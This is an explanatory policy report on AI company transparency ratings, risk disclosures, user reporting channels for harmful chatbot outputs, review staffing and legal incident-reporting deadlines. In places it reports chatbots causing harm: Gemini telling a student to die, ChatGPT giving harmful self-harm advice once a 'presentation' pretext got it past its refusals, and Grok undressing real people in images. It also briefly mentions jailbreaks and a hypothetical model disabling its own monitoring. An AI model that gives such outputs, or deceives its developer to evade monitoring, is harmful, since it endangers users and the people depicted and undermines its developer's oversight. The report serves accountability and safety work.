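Two large assessments from 2025 scored what AI companies had published before SB 53 took effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) covered company transparency in general, from training data and energy use to the effects of models on society. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13 on 100 indicators, each worth one point for a specified disclosure. Seven of the 13 prepared their own reports for the index. The researchers gathered public information on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, with some help from AI agents whose findings they checked by hand.

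The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41, close to the average of 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little reason to seek a very good one.

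The fall is partly due to the method, because the 2025 edition changed many of the indicators and rated several companies for the first time. The method also helps explain the rise in 2024, the first year companies could submit new information directly to the researchers. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, which is probably too much for the new indicators alone to explain.

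The most useful finding for someone writing a model report is that companies published many test results but often too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the work. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the answers can score high without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. On a test of whether the model refuses dangerous requests, the same overlap could make it look safer than it is.

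Stelling and colleagues looked only at safety frameworks, but in more depth. They rated the twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave reasons and suggested improvements for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion.

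| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The peer ceiling is the score of an imaginary company that matches the best competitor on every criterion. It is a good answer to a company that says better commitments are impractical, because at least one competitor has already made each of them. The gap between actual scores and the ceiling is widest in governance, where a company could improve quickly by copying others. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, although any company with $500 million in revenue can afford one, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Risk analysis is harder to improve. Even the imaginary company scores only 39% there, which suggests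 that nobody yet knows how to do some of what the criteria require.

Nearly all the frameworks had three other weaknesses. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, because they tested for familiar categories such as biological weapons and hacking and had no process for noticing others. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. They mostly addressed loss of control over a model by describing research they hoped to do.

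These percentages depend on the criteria used, which follow an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the ratings. A company could fairly reply that frontier AI does not resemble a nuclear power station. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field and that scoring involves judgment. The ranking of two companies a few points apart therefore means little. A score of zero for internal audit is harder to dismiss, since it doesn't depend on fine distinctions.

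A more basic limit of both assessments is that they rate what companies write. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework contained a commitment, but did not test whether the safeguard worked or whether the company did what it had promised. Critics have accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own framework. Suppose one developer describes in ten precise pages a content filter that misses a third of dangerous requests, while another describes in two vague paragraphs a filter that misses 1%. The first would get the higher score despite having the more dangerous product. IBM's score of 95 likewise shows that IBM disclosed a great deal, not that its models are safer than Anthropic's. A buyer or regulator can use such ratings to find out which companies have made promises worth checking, but someone still has to check whether the companies kept them.

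### Comparing disclosures with what went wrong

Researchers can also judge a disclosure by whether it covered the harms that later occurred. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale, using the risk sections of companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, rather than safety frameworks or model reports. Companies must warn investors of material risks in these sections and can face legal liability for misleading statements, so one might expect them to take some care.

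The researchers collected 9,001 incidents of harm involving AI from three public databases, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Two AI models sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk, and the researchers checked samples by hand. For 1,901 incidents, the company had filed both before and after the incident. The company disclosed that type of risk neither before nor after the incident in half of these cases, both before and after in 45%, and only after in 5%.

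Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. Allmendinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with two incidents from November 2024 involving Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, a type of harm Alphabet had warned of in its filings. Changes to Google's search algorithms also cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, which was not a type of harm covered in the filings.

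The definition of a material risk explains much of this. Companies must disclose risks that matter to investors, and a news outlet in Turkey can lose most of its readers without costing Alphabet anything. The 50% figure also depends on how finely the researchers sorted the risks. With seven broad categories instead of 24 types, 42% of incidents still had no matching disclosure, and if a warning about any AI harm counted as a match, 26% still had none. Many of the matches were also loose, since almost half of the valid ones relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

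Safety frameworks can also leave out harms like these, though for a different reason. State law requires them to cover catastrophic risks, so they wouldn't have to mention the message to the student or the loss of Turkish readers. Model reports could fill part of the gap, but they tend to have omissions too. Rao and colleagues compared model cards with recorded incidents and found that developers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, according to Allmendinger and colleagues.

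Requiring companies to mention more risks might not help. Earlier research on cybersecurity found that companies that warned of breaches were more likely to suffer them later, so investors could learn something from the warnings. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity disclosure in 2011, companies began to include such warnings whether or not they were particularly exposed, and the connection between warnings and later breaches weakened. An AI developer that lists 40 possible harms in every model report would have warned of almost any incident, but readers would learn very little from the list.

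A drafter can run a small version of the same comparison before publishing. The drafter lists the past year's incidents with the company's own models and similar ones, adds the most common user complaints, and notes where each would appear in the framework or the model report. This requires the company to know what its users have been complaining about. Some items will fit in neither document, and for each of those the company can add a test or a restriction on use, or write down why it left the harm out. SB 53 permits these additions and encourages developers to disclose more than the minimum in their model reports.

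## Building a channel through which people can report harmful outputs

A company can compare its safety documents with its users' complaints only if people have a workable way to complain. The usual reporting form comes from social media, where a harmful post stays at one address and anyone who sees it can report it. AI outputs are different, so a company that copies the form unchanged will miss many of the people it most needs to reach.

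### How an AI output differs from a post

Usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer, so if that person doesn't report it, nobody will. Thousands of people may see a social media post, and any of them can report it. The chatbot's user may also have wanted the harmful answer. For example, a man who asks for help tracking his former partner's phone has no reason to complain when the chatbot helps him. User reports are therefore a fair source of information about answers that upset users, but a very poor one about answers that users meant to use against someone else.

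A chatbot may also never repeat the reported answer. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, explains that models generate answers by probability, so even developers can't know in advance how a chatbot will respond to a prompt. A reviewer who enters the reported question may therefore get a harmless answer even if the report is accurate. Unlike deleting a post, deleting an answer from one user's history doesn't keep other people from seeing it, because the model is just as likely to give it to them.

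The victim of a harmful output may never have used the service. For example, a woman whose colleague used it to make a fake nude image of her may have no account, no conversation to flag and no idea what he typed.

| Person reporting | What she probably has | What the channel must allow |
|---|---|---|
| The user who got the answer | The whole conversation | A report that starts from the answer, with the text attached |
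| A parent or teacher | A look at someone else's phone, perhaps a screenshot | A report on another person's behalf |
| Someone shown in a fake image | A copy or a link, but not the prompt | A report without an account, with a file attached |
| A bystander | A link or a description | A report from someone who isn't the victim |

### What the large services offer

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT users can report an answer by tapping the thumbs-down under it, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern", and following the prompts. OpenAI has separate routes for reporting advertisements, conversations shared by link, and custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular task and can publish. Someone using a custom GPT can report either the conversation or the GPT itself. Companion services such as Character.AI also need to let people report a character separately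 from a conversation, because users create many of the characters, and a character built to be abusive calls for a different response than one bad message does.

Anthropic's *Report a Concern* explains to Australian users that reports about Claude begin with the thumbs-down button. Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* also lists a report button on shared conversations, a web form open to the public, and an email address for safety problems. People who write to that address should include enough detail for staff to replicate the problem, which is reasonable to ask of a researcher but hard for a frightened parent.

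For Gemini on the web, Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* describes a "Report legal issue" option in the menu below each response and a general "Report a problem" option in the help panel. The chatbot Grok often answers in public on X. These answers are posts, so other X users can report harmful ones through the post's menu, but they can't do that for answers Grok gives in private.

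Putting safety reports behind the thumbs-down keeps the screen simple, and people already know the button. But people also use it for answers that are dull or wrong, and a parent who has just read dangerous advice on a child's phone may not guess that a rating button leads to the safety team. A small "Report" label beside the thumbs-down would add little to the screen. It would also separate complaints about harm from complaints about quality, so staff wouldn't have to sort them later.

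### The Meta case and the number of clicks

The European Commission's case against Meta is the best guide to what a regulator will accept as an easy reporting form. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 and issued preliminary findings in October 2025, which concerned both the steps needed to report illegal content and users' ability to challenge moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta had also demanded more information than the DSA requires, according to heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*.

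On 30 November 2026 the Commission made a set of commitments by Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta thereby avoided a fine, as CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026) reported. The changes are unusually concrete, and The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) lists them:

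- People will reach the reporting tool within two clicks, where they previously needed 11 to 20.
- The form will fill in the web address and the name of anyone who is signed in.
- People will choose from common categories such as fraud or illegal goods and won't have to give a legal explanation.
- Meta will remove emotionally manipulative language, including prompts to consult a lawyer before reporting.
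- Reports of illegal content will be separate from reports about Meta's own rules.
- People who appeal will get a text box for their reasons and can attach up to three files.

An AI company can use most of this as a checklist. Reporting a ChatGPT output takes three taps before the prompts begin, which is much closer to Meta's new standard than to Meta's old one. OpenAI's web form does less well. *Report Content* asks anyone who thinks something is illegal to explain why in detail and to name the specific law "whenever possible", and warns that the company may be unable to act without enough information. The company's lawyers know which law a fake image breaks, but few of its victims do.

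Facebook recorded few reports of illegal content in Germany because users had to submit them through a separate legal form, which they rarely found. A company can avoid this by using one button and one form for all reports. After the person describes the problem, the form can ask whether they think it is against the law, with "I don't know" as an answer. Staff can then separate reports of illegal content from reports of rule violations.

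### Accounts and categories

Requiring an account to file a report discourages spam and gives the company a way to reply. It also shuts out people without accounts, such as someone depicted in a fake image, who would have to sign up with the service that harmed her. OpenAI lets people report a shared conversation without signing in, according to its *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, and there is little reason to be stricter with other reports. An email address and a reference number are enough for a reply, but the address should be optional, especially for people who live with the user they are reporting.

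An open form will attract some malicious or careless reports. Anthropic reserves the right, after a warning, to stop processing notices from users who often submit manifestly unfounded ones. That seems fair as long as rejected reports aren't automatically considered unfounded. A parent may sincerely report six answers that turn out to be within the rules, and then a seventh that is harmful.

People in distress choose badly from long lists of categories, even though such lists look useful to the staff who must sort the reports. Suppose a chatbot tells a 14-year-old girl how to hide an eating disorder from her parents. Some parents will report this under self-harm, and others under child safety, medical advice or dangerous activities. Six or seven plain choices, including "something else", are probably enough. Reviewers can assign a finer category afterwards. The company should keep both the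 person's choice and the reviewer's, since a persistent difference between them suggests that the form is confusing.

Every form should include the question "Is someone in danger now?" A person who answers yes should see crisis contacts immediately, and reviewers should read that report first.

### What the report should save, and who agrees to it

A link is usually enough evidence to report a social media post, but to investigate an AI output, engineers need the question, the answer, the earlier messages, any files, the model version and the time, as well as anything the service remembered about the user or found on the web. Few people could supply all of this, so the form should attach it automatically, and quickly, before the chat is deleted. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) notes that ChatGPT keeps temporary chats for 30 days, so a parent who finds a screenshot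 six weeks later may have the only copy.

A reporting tool that gathers evidence automatically can collect far more than the person intended. According to Google, when someone reports a Gemini response in its office software, the report includes the prompts, the response, and context documents and emails. Those emails may come from colleagues who know nothing about the report. According to Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?*, people who submit a report thereby let the company access their input and output to improve its services, worldwide and for as long as the intellectual property rights last.

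Mistral at least explains this before the person reports, and a company can't fix an answer it isn't allowed to read. But someone who has just described an abusive relationship to a chatbot may be willing to let the company read the conversation to judge the complaint, but not use it to improve the product. A better form would show exactly what it will send, let the person remove files and earlier messages, and ask for permission to use the conversation for product improvement through a separate, unticked checkbox.

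Someone who reports an output from another person's conversation can't give the company permission to read that conversation. If a woman reports an image that her colleague made, for example, the company probably still has the conversation in which he made it. Its terms should warn users that staff may read a conversation after a credible report of serious harm to another person. She should learn the outcome of her report, but she doesn't need to see what else he typed.

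Users also need some assurance that a report won't be used against them. A person who asked a risky question out of curiosity and got an alarming answer may fear losing her account if she shows it to the company. Security researchers are often promised protection for work done in good faith, known as a safe harbor. A company could similarly promise not to suspend ordinary users over the contents of their own reports, with stated exceptions such as sexual images of children.

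### Acknowledgement, reasons and appeal

In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested how OpenAI responds to reports of harmful outputs. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how the group's researchers created an account for a fictional 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about suicide and self-harm and one about eating disorders. They picked the 20 most harmful answers and reported each one through OpenAI's web form for EU users. Over the next two weeks they received one reply, which arrived after seven days and didn't indicate which report it answered.

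The researchers had sometimes overcome the chatbot's reluctance by telling it that the material was for a presentation. Twenty reports from one account are a small sample, and a missing reply doesn't prove that nobody read the report. But OpenAI now tells people on its form that they should receive a message confirming receipt, and this test measured whether people got a reply. Any regulator or journalist could repeat the test in an afternoon.

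An automatic acknowledgement with a number, a date and a copy of the report costs almost nothing. The decision takes longer, and the company should say how long. OpenAI aims to review complaints under Australia's online safety law within 10 business days, though complex ones may take more time, according to OpenAI's *The Australian Online Safety Act*. The person should then learn whether the company agreed with her, under which rule, and what it did. For example:

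> Our reviewer agreed that the answer you reported on 16 September (report 4127) broke our rule on eating disorders. We have added the conversation to the tests for our next model. Until that model is released, the current one may still give similar answers.

The last sentence is uncomfortable to write, but it is true of most chatbots, and the parent needs to know it.

OpenAI's form instead says that the company will notify the "content owner" if it acts on a violation of its policies. On a social network, that is the author of the removed post, who may want to object. A private chatbot answer has no such author, and the person with the greatest interest in the decision is usually the one who reported it. Except where the company has removed a custom GPT or a character that another user built, appeals will therefore come mostly from people whose reports it rejected. They need a place to write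 their reasons and attach evidence, which Meta has now promised, and a different reviewer should read what they submit.

Language barriers can make a reporting channel ineffective. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* asks people to write in English and says the company will translate messages in other languages with internal tools and answer in English. A service that can chat fluently in Greek could also acknowledge complaints in Greek.

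### Does the EU's notice duty cover ChatGPT?

Article 16 of the DSA contains the fullest legal duty to run a reporting channel. It requires hosting services, which store information at a user's request, to let anyone report illegal content through an electronic mechanism that is easy to find and use. The mechanism should make it easy for people to explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location, provide their name and email address, and confirm that they are reporting in good faith. People reporting child sexual abuse don't have to identify themselves. The service must confirm receipt if it has the person's contact details, decide carefully and without bias, and tell the person its decision and how to contest it.

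The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, but the DSA doesn't specify whether search engines are hosting services. It lists three kinds of intermediary: services that only transmit information, services that store it briefly to speed up transmission, and hosting services. It doesn't assign search engines to any of them. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that they belong in the last group because the list seems to be complete, lawmakers rejected a separate category for search engines, and search engines store queries to personalize results. Their weakest claim is that users request this storage. Users request search results, and many would prefer that the company not keep their queries.

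Even if they are right about search engines, it may not help a person who complains about a chatbot's answer. Philipp Hacker and colleagues had argued in 2023 that a generative model isn't a hosting service because the model produces the text, not the user. Lorente and Gardhouse accept this for outputs. They base their case for ChatGPT on what users do supply, namely prompts and the instructions for custom GPTs. Applied to the things people might report, the argument gives uneven results:

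| What the person reports | Case for an Article 16 duty |
|---|---|
| A published custom GPT | Strong, because a user wrote the instructions and asked OpenAI to store and publish them |
| A conversation that a user shared by link | Fairly strong, because the user asked OpenAI to keep it available |
| An illegal web page in ChatGPT's search results | Depends on whether search engines are hosting services |
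| A private answer | Weak, because the model wrote it |

Private answers are the most common case and the least protected. Much harmful advice is also legal, so a complaint about a crash diet for a teenager could fall outside Article 16 both because the answer was private and because the advice was legal.

OpenAI's position is ambiguous. Its help page offers a form for reporting illegal content "pursuant to Article 16", which suggests that the company accepts the duty for at least part of its service. But its DSA report for 2024 described the relevant content as material that users provide or publish and third-party material that appears in ChatGPT search. Neither description clearly includes what the model itself writes. No court has settled the question, which matters more as use of ChatGPT search grows. The service had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September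 2026.

The Commission may also be able to reach private answers through the systemic risk assessment that OpenAI must carry out from January 2027. The designation concerns search, but Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a case for treating the chat function as a related system that the assessment has to cover. If the assessment does cover chat, the Commission could ask how OpenAI learns about harmful answers and why its reporting channel is good enough. That would put pressure on the company to provide a decent form, but it wouldn't give an individual parent a right to a reply.

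### The 48-hour rule and the Grok images

In the first days of 2026, X users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, often to undress them. *Counter AI chatbot abuse by mandating user feedback channels, transparency* (Koh, 2026), written from Singapore, recounts that Grok complied with requests for sexually explicit and violent images of people, many of them women and children, without their consent. X first limited the feature to paying subscribers and later said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

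The Take It Down Act of May 2025 had already made it a crime in the United States to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. It also requires platforms that mainly carry users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. But platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up the request process, so in January 2026 victims did not yet have a legal right to removal within 48 hours.

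If the same thing happened today, the deadline would help some victims. The law plainly covers platforms like X, and a woman who found a fake nude of herself in a public reply could send a signed request that identifies the image, states that she didn't consent and gives her contact details. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a platform that ignores valid requests.

The act would help other victims less. It covers only nudity and sexually explicit conduct, and many of the Grok images showed people in bikinis or underwear. Only the person shown, or someone acting for them, can make the request, so a bystander's report doesn't start the deadline for removal. The act also applies only to published images, not to those a user makes in private and emails to friends.

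The larger difficulty is that the act's duty to remove identical copies of a fake image doesn't cover new versions, which an image generator can produce in seconds with a different pose or background. A victim could have every request granted and still have to keep filing new ones. The useful remedy is for the generator to stop making images of her at all. For that to happen, the reporting form has to send her complaint to the team that controls the model as well as to the moderators who remove posts, though the act doesn't require this.

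Fast removal also has a drawback. Critics warned that false requests could lead platforms to remove lawful pictures, and the act gives people no procedure for objecting when a platform removes their images. An AI company that adopts its own 48-hour target could add a quick appeal for the person who posted the image.

### App stores, China, Australia and Singapore

Since early 2024, Google Play, the app store for Android phones, has required apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive content to the developer without leaving the app. Google also expects developers to use the reports to improve their filters. The rule covers far more companies than the American frontier laws do, including small firms such as one whose homework app runs on another company's model. Google can remove an app that lacks a reporting feature, which many developers would fear more than a fine.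 But the rule doesn't require developers to reply to users or publish any figures, and it doesn't apply to firms that have only a website.

Since August 2023, China's interim rules on generative AI have required providers to offer a convenient way to complain, publish their procedure and response times, handle complaints promptly and report back on the result. As written, these rules suit chatbot users better than Article 16 does, because they apply to the AI service itself, regardless of who wrote the text. They also require providers to keep out content that the state prohibits, so the complaint channel serves censorship as well as safety. Koh also describes a later Chinese proposal that would require a human to take over any conversation about suicide and notify a guardian or emergency contact.

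Australians who are dissatisfied with how a company handles their complaint can go to a regulator. Under Australia's industry standards for online services, Anthropic and OpenAI both offer Australians a form for complaints about whether the company is meeting its duties, as well as the ordinary tools for reporting an answer. Both also direct people to the eSafety Commissioner, which investigates complaints and can help get harmful material removed. This outside channel matters most to people whose complaints the company has rejected. It also gives the regulator complaints of its own to compare with the company's account.

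Singapore was still considering its approach in March 2026. Academics there called for a rule requiring companies to let users flag harmful answers, as on social media, and for annual reports like those California requires from operators of companion chatbots. Rahayu Mahzam, a minister of state, told Parliament that the authorities were already studying safeguards and that chatbots inside social media services carried particular risks because children could reach them more easily. As of January, Singapore's police had received no reports from local victims of the Grok images. This is weak evidence that there were no local victims, since a victim may not know that an image exists or that the police would want to hear about it.

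### A separate route for researchers

Researchers who find a repeatable way to make a model misbehave need a separate channel, and many companies don't have one. A vulnerability disclosure policy tells outsiders which flaws they may look for, how to report them and whether the company pays for reports. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for such policies at 264 AI vendors by searching company websites, bug bounty platforms and the standard files in which websites list security contacts. They found no channel for 36% of the vendors, and only 18% of the vendors mentioned AI-specific problems.

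Vendors that did mention AI mostly wanted reports of conventional security flaws. Policies that mentioned problems such as unauthorized access to data almost always accepted reports of them. Policies accepted reports of harmful or insecure output in 10 of 22 mentions and ruled them out in the other 12. They accepted reports of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its refusals, in three of 11 mentions.

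Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving vendors in the sample. Content-safety problems, such as toxic or false output, made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors treated them as in scope for vulnerability reports. Because the first figure is a share of incidents and the second a share of companies, the gap between them doesn't measure how many reports went missing. The incident database also relies on news coverage, which favors shocking chatbot answers over quiet security repairs. Even so, the formal programs clearly deal mostly with problems other than those the public complains about.

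Some vendors regarded the behavior as normal for a language model, and others saw no measurable security impact. Five excluded problems that a researcher couldn't reproduce consistently. OpenAI argued that such issues aren't separate flaws that its engineers can fix directly. Much of this reasoning makes sense for a program that pays per bug, because a company can't pay for every odd output, but it is a poor reason for not giving people anywhere to report the problem.

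Eight vendors, including OpenAI, kept safety problems out of their paid bug bounty programs and directed researchers to a form or email address without rewards. A few went further. Google has a dedicated program for abuse risks, and Anthropic pays for *universal jailbreaks*, which defeat a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track content-safety problems through a dedicated safety channel and share data with outside researchers, but they don't argue that all such problems belong in bug bounties.

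A good researcher channel would ask for the method, the number of attempts and how many succeeded. A jailbreak that works in 30 of 100 tries is a serious finding, but a reviewer who tries it once will probably see it fail. The policy should also offer a safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith, and give a date for the first reply. Among the policies that mention AI, 67% offered a safe harbor and 65% committed to a service standard such as a response time. Both rates were at least roughly twice those of other policies.

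The channel must also carry reports between companies. If a researcher finds that a homework app will explain how to make a weapon, the fault may lie in a model that the app's maker rents from another company and can't change. Piao and colleagues suggest that app makers either forward such reports or state which model they use and where its developer accepts reports. Forwarding is better for ordinary users, such as a parent whose child was given the instructions, because they shouldn't have to work out whose model the app uses. The app's maker can remove the child's name, pass on the conversation with the family's permission, and tell the parent which company now has the complaint.

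## Handling the reports and passing serious cases on

Even a company with an excellent reporting form can mishandle the reports it receives. Most reports are minor and a few concern someone in immediate danger, but they all arrive in the same queue. Staff have to find the urgent ones quickly, fix what they can, and recognize the rare case that they must pass to an outside authority.

### One report from arrival to closure

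Suppose a mother presses the report button because a chatbot has told her 14-year-old daughter how to hide an eating disorder. As soon as the report arrives, the system should create a numbered entry and save the conversation, the model version and the time. Staff should add to the entry without overwriting it. Complaints sent by email or through an app store also need numbered entries, or the log will include only reports made with the button.

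Software then looks for duplicates. Two chatbot answers are rarely identical, so it has to group reports by meaning, and it finds 11 others from that month about hiding meals from parents. Staff should link the 12 reports so that engineers can see the fault is common. They should also keep each report open, because each may concern a different child and each parent should get an answer.

The next step is to judge severity, which determines how long a report waits. Staff can ask how bad the harm could be, how soon it could happen, whether anyone could undo it and how many other people might get the same answer. If a user writes that he has just taken an overdose, someone should read the report within the hour, even at night. Someone should read report 4127 the same day, while a complaint about a rude answer can wait two weeks.

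The reviewer reads the whole conversation, decides whether the answer broke a rule, and writes down which rule and why. A California bill would require a similar record for some conversations with companion chatbots. As introduced in April 2026, it would pause the chatbot if a user expressed an intent to harm themselves or others twice within 72 hours. The pause would last until a human moderator had read the exchange, chosen a response and documented the reasons, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026). A person in crisis could wait a long time if the operator had too few moderators.

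Engineers then try to reproduce the answer with the same model version, settings and earlier messages. If the model gives the dangerous advice in 5% of attempts, an engineer who tries once has a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the advice at least once. Reviewers should therefore uphold a report based on the saved conversation, even if no one can reproduce the answer.

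The company can act on the account, the model or both. The daughter did nothing wrong, so her account should stay open while engineers change the model or its filters. If a man has used the chatbot to track his former partner's phone, the company should probably close his account, and also fix the model because other people could ask for the same thing. The company then tells the mother what it decided and keeps the report open until someone has tested the fix.

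That test needs more attempts than people tend to expect. If engineers see no harmful answers in *n* independent attempts, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below:

3 ÷ *n*

With 59 clean attempts, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 5%, which was the rate before the repair, so the test hasn't shown any improvement. With 300 clean attempts, the limit is 1%. Engineers should also vary the wording and check that the model still helps a girl who asks how to tell her parents about an eating disorder. They should repeat the test on each new model, since later training can undo a repair.

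An auditor can find many failures in this process from the records alone, without reading any conversations.

| Step | How it fails | Sign in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Staff log a report only when they open it | Every report has a waiting time close to zero |
| Removing duplicates | Software merges unrelated cases | One case contains hundreds of reports about several models |
| Sorting by severity | The software works badly in some languages | Almost no severe reports in Greek, but many in English |
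| Human review | Reviewers accept whatever the software suggests | Decisions take seconds and almost never differ from the suggestion |
| Reproduction | An engineer tries once and gives up | Many reports closed as "could not reproduce" after one attempt |
| Action | Staff deal with the account and ignore the model | Upheld reports with no task for engineers |
| Answer | Staff close the report without telling anyone | More closed reports than replies |
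| Check of the repair | Nobody repeats the test on a new model | The last test is older than the current model |

### How many reviewers a company needs

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that was assigned to search millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up with the disturbing content. User reports are far fewer than messages, but reviewing them poses a similar staffing problem.

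A company might receive 20,000 user reports a week, 200 of them severe. A reviewer who spends eight minutes on each report can read 300 in a 40-hour week, so the company would need 67 reviewers to read everything, assuming no absences. If software passes on only the 15% of reports that look most serious, ten reviewers can read those 3,000 reports.

If the software catches 90% of the severe reports, it passes on 180 and closes 20. Nobody at the company reads those 20, though each describes something like an overdose or a threat to a child. The company won't see the problem in its ordinary figures either, because the software has recorded all 20 as minor.

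A second check would have reviewers read a random sample of the 17,000 reports that the software closed. One extra reviewer could read 300 a week, and the expected number of severe reports among them is:

300 × 20 ÷ 17,000 ≈ 0.35

So the extra reviewer would find about one missed case every three weeks. A 10% sample would take six extra reviewers and still find only two of the 20 cases missed each week.

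| Arrangement | Reviewers | Severe reports missed each week |
|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 67 | None, if reviewers make no mistakes |
| Software passes on 15% | 10 | 20 |
| The same, plus 300 closed reports at random | 11 | 19.6 on average |
| The same, plus 1,700 closed reports at random | 16 | 18 on average |
| The same, plus the 600 closed reports nearest the cut-off | 12 | 8, if 12 of the 20 are among them |

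A random check is a poor way to help individual people, but it is the only item in the table that gives an unbiased estimate of how many severe reports the software misses. Over 13 weeks, one reviewer would read 3,900 closed reports. If five of them turned out to be severe, the company would estimate that it was missing 5 ÷ 3,900 × 17,000, or about 22 a week. The 95% range is wide, from roughly 7 to 51, but even the low end would show that the software was missing some severe reports.

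To catch more of the missed cases, reviewers can read the closed reports that the software scored just below the cut-off. The table assumes that 12 of the 20 missed reports are among the 600 closest to the cut-off, which two extra reviewers could read. In effect, this lowers the cut-off so that people read 18% of all reports instead of 15%. It won't catch a report that the software scored far too low, for example because a teenager used slang for self-harm. That is another reason for reviewers to start with reports that someone is in danger now, whatever their score.

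Ten reviewers who can read 3,000 reports a week have no spare time if 3,000 arrive. If a news story raises the volume by 20% for a month, they fall 600 reports further behind each week. Managers should watch the age of the oldest unread severe report, because the average waiting time can look acceptable while a few people wait for weeks.

### When the law requires a report to the authorities

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

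- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

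Only the fourth category can apply before anyone is harmed. If thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this definition until somebody was hurt. New York uses the same four categories.

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it but doesn't define discovery. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act, gives the developer 72 hours from deciding that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe it has. The second condition prevents a company from gaining time by postponing its decision.

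Suppose engineers find logs on 1 March 2027 suggesting that a model has disabled its own monitoring, and a committee confirms this on 9 March. If the logs were enough for a reasonable belief, the New York report would have been due on 4 March, five days before the committee decided. In California, the company could argue that its report is due on 24 March, although filing by 16 March would be safer. Both states accept amended reports, so a company can send each a short first report by the earliest date and correct it later.

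If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so a user who tells a chatbot that he plans to kill his neighbor doesn't trigger it.

The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold. Its definition of a *serious incident* includes one that directly or indirectly leads to a single death or to serious harm to one person's health. Providers of models with systemic risk must report such incidents without undue delay, and the code of practice sets deadlines that depend on the harm. Signatories must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

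| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | A decision, or a reasonable belief, that one has occurred | 72 hours | New York's Department of Financial Services |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, imminent danger | Discovery that the incident poses the danger | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |
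| EU code of practice | Awareness that the model was involved in a serious incident | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| US law on child sexual abuse material | Actual knowledge of apparent material | As soon as reasonably possible | National Center for Missing & Exploited Children |

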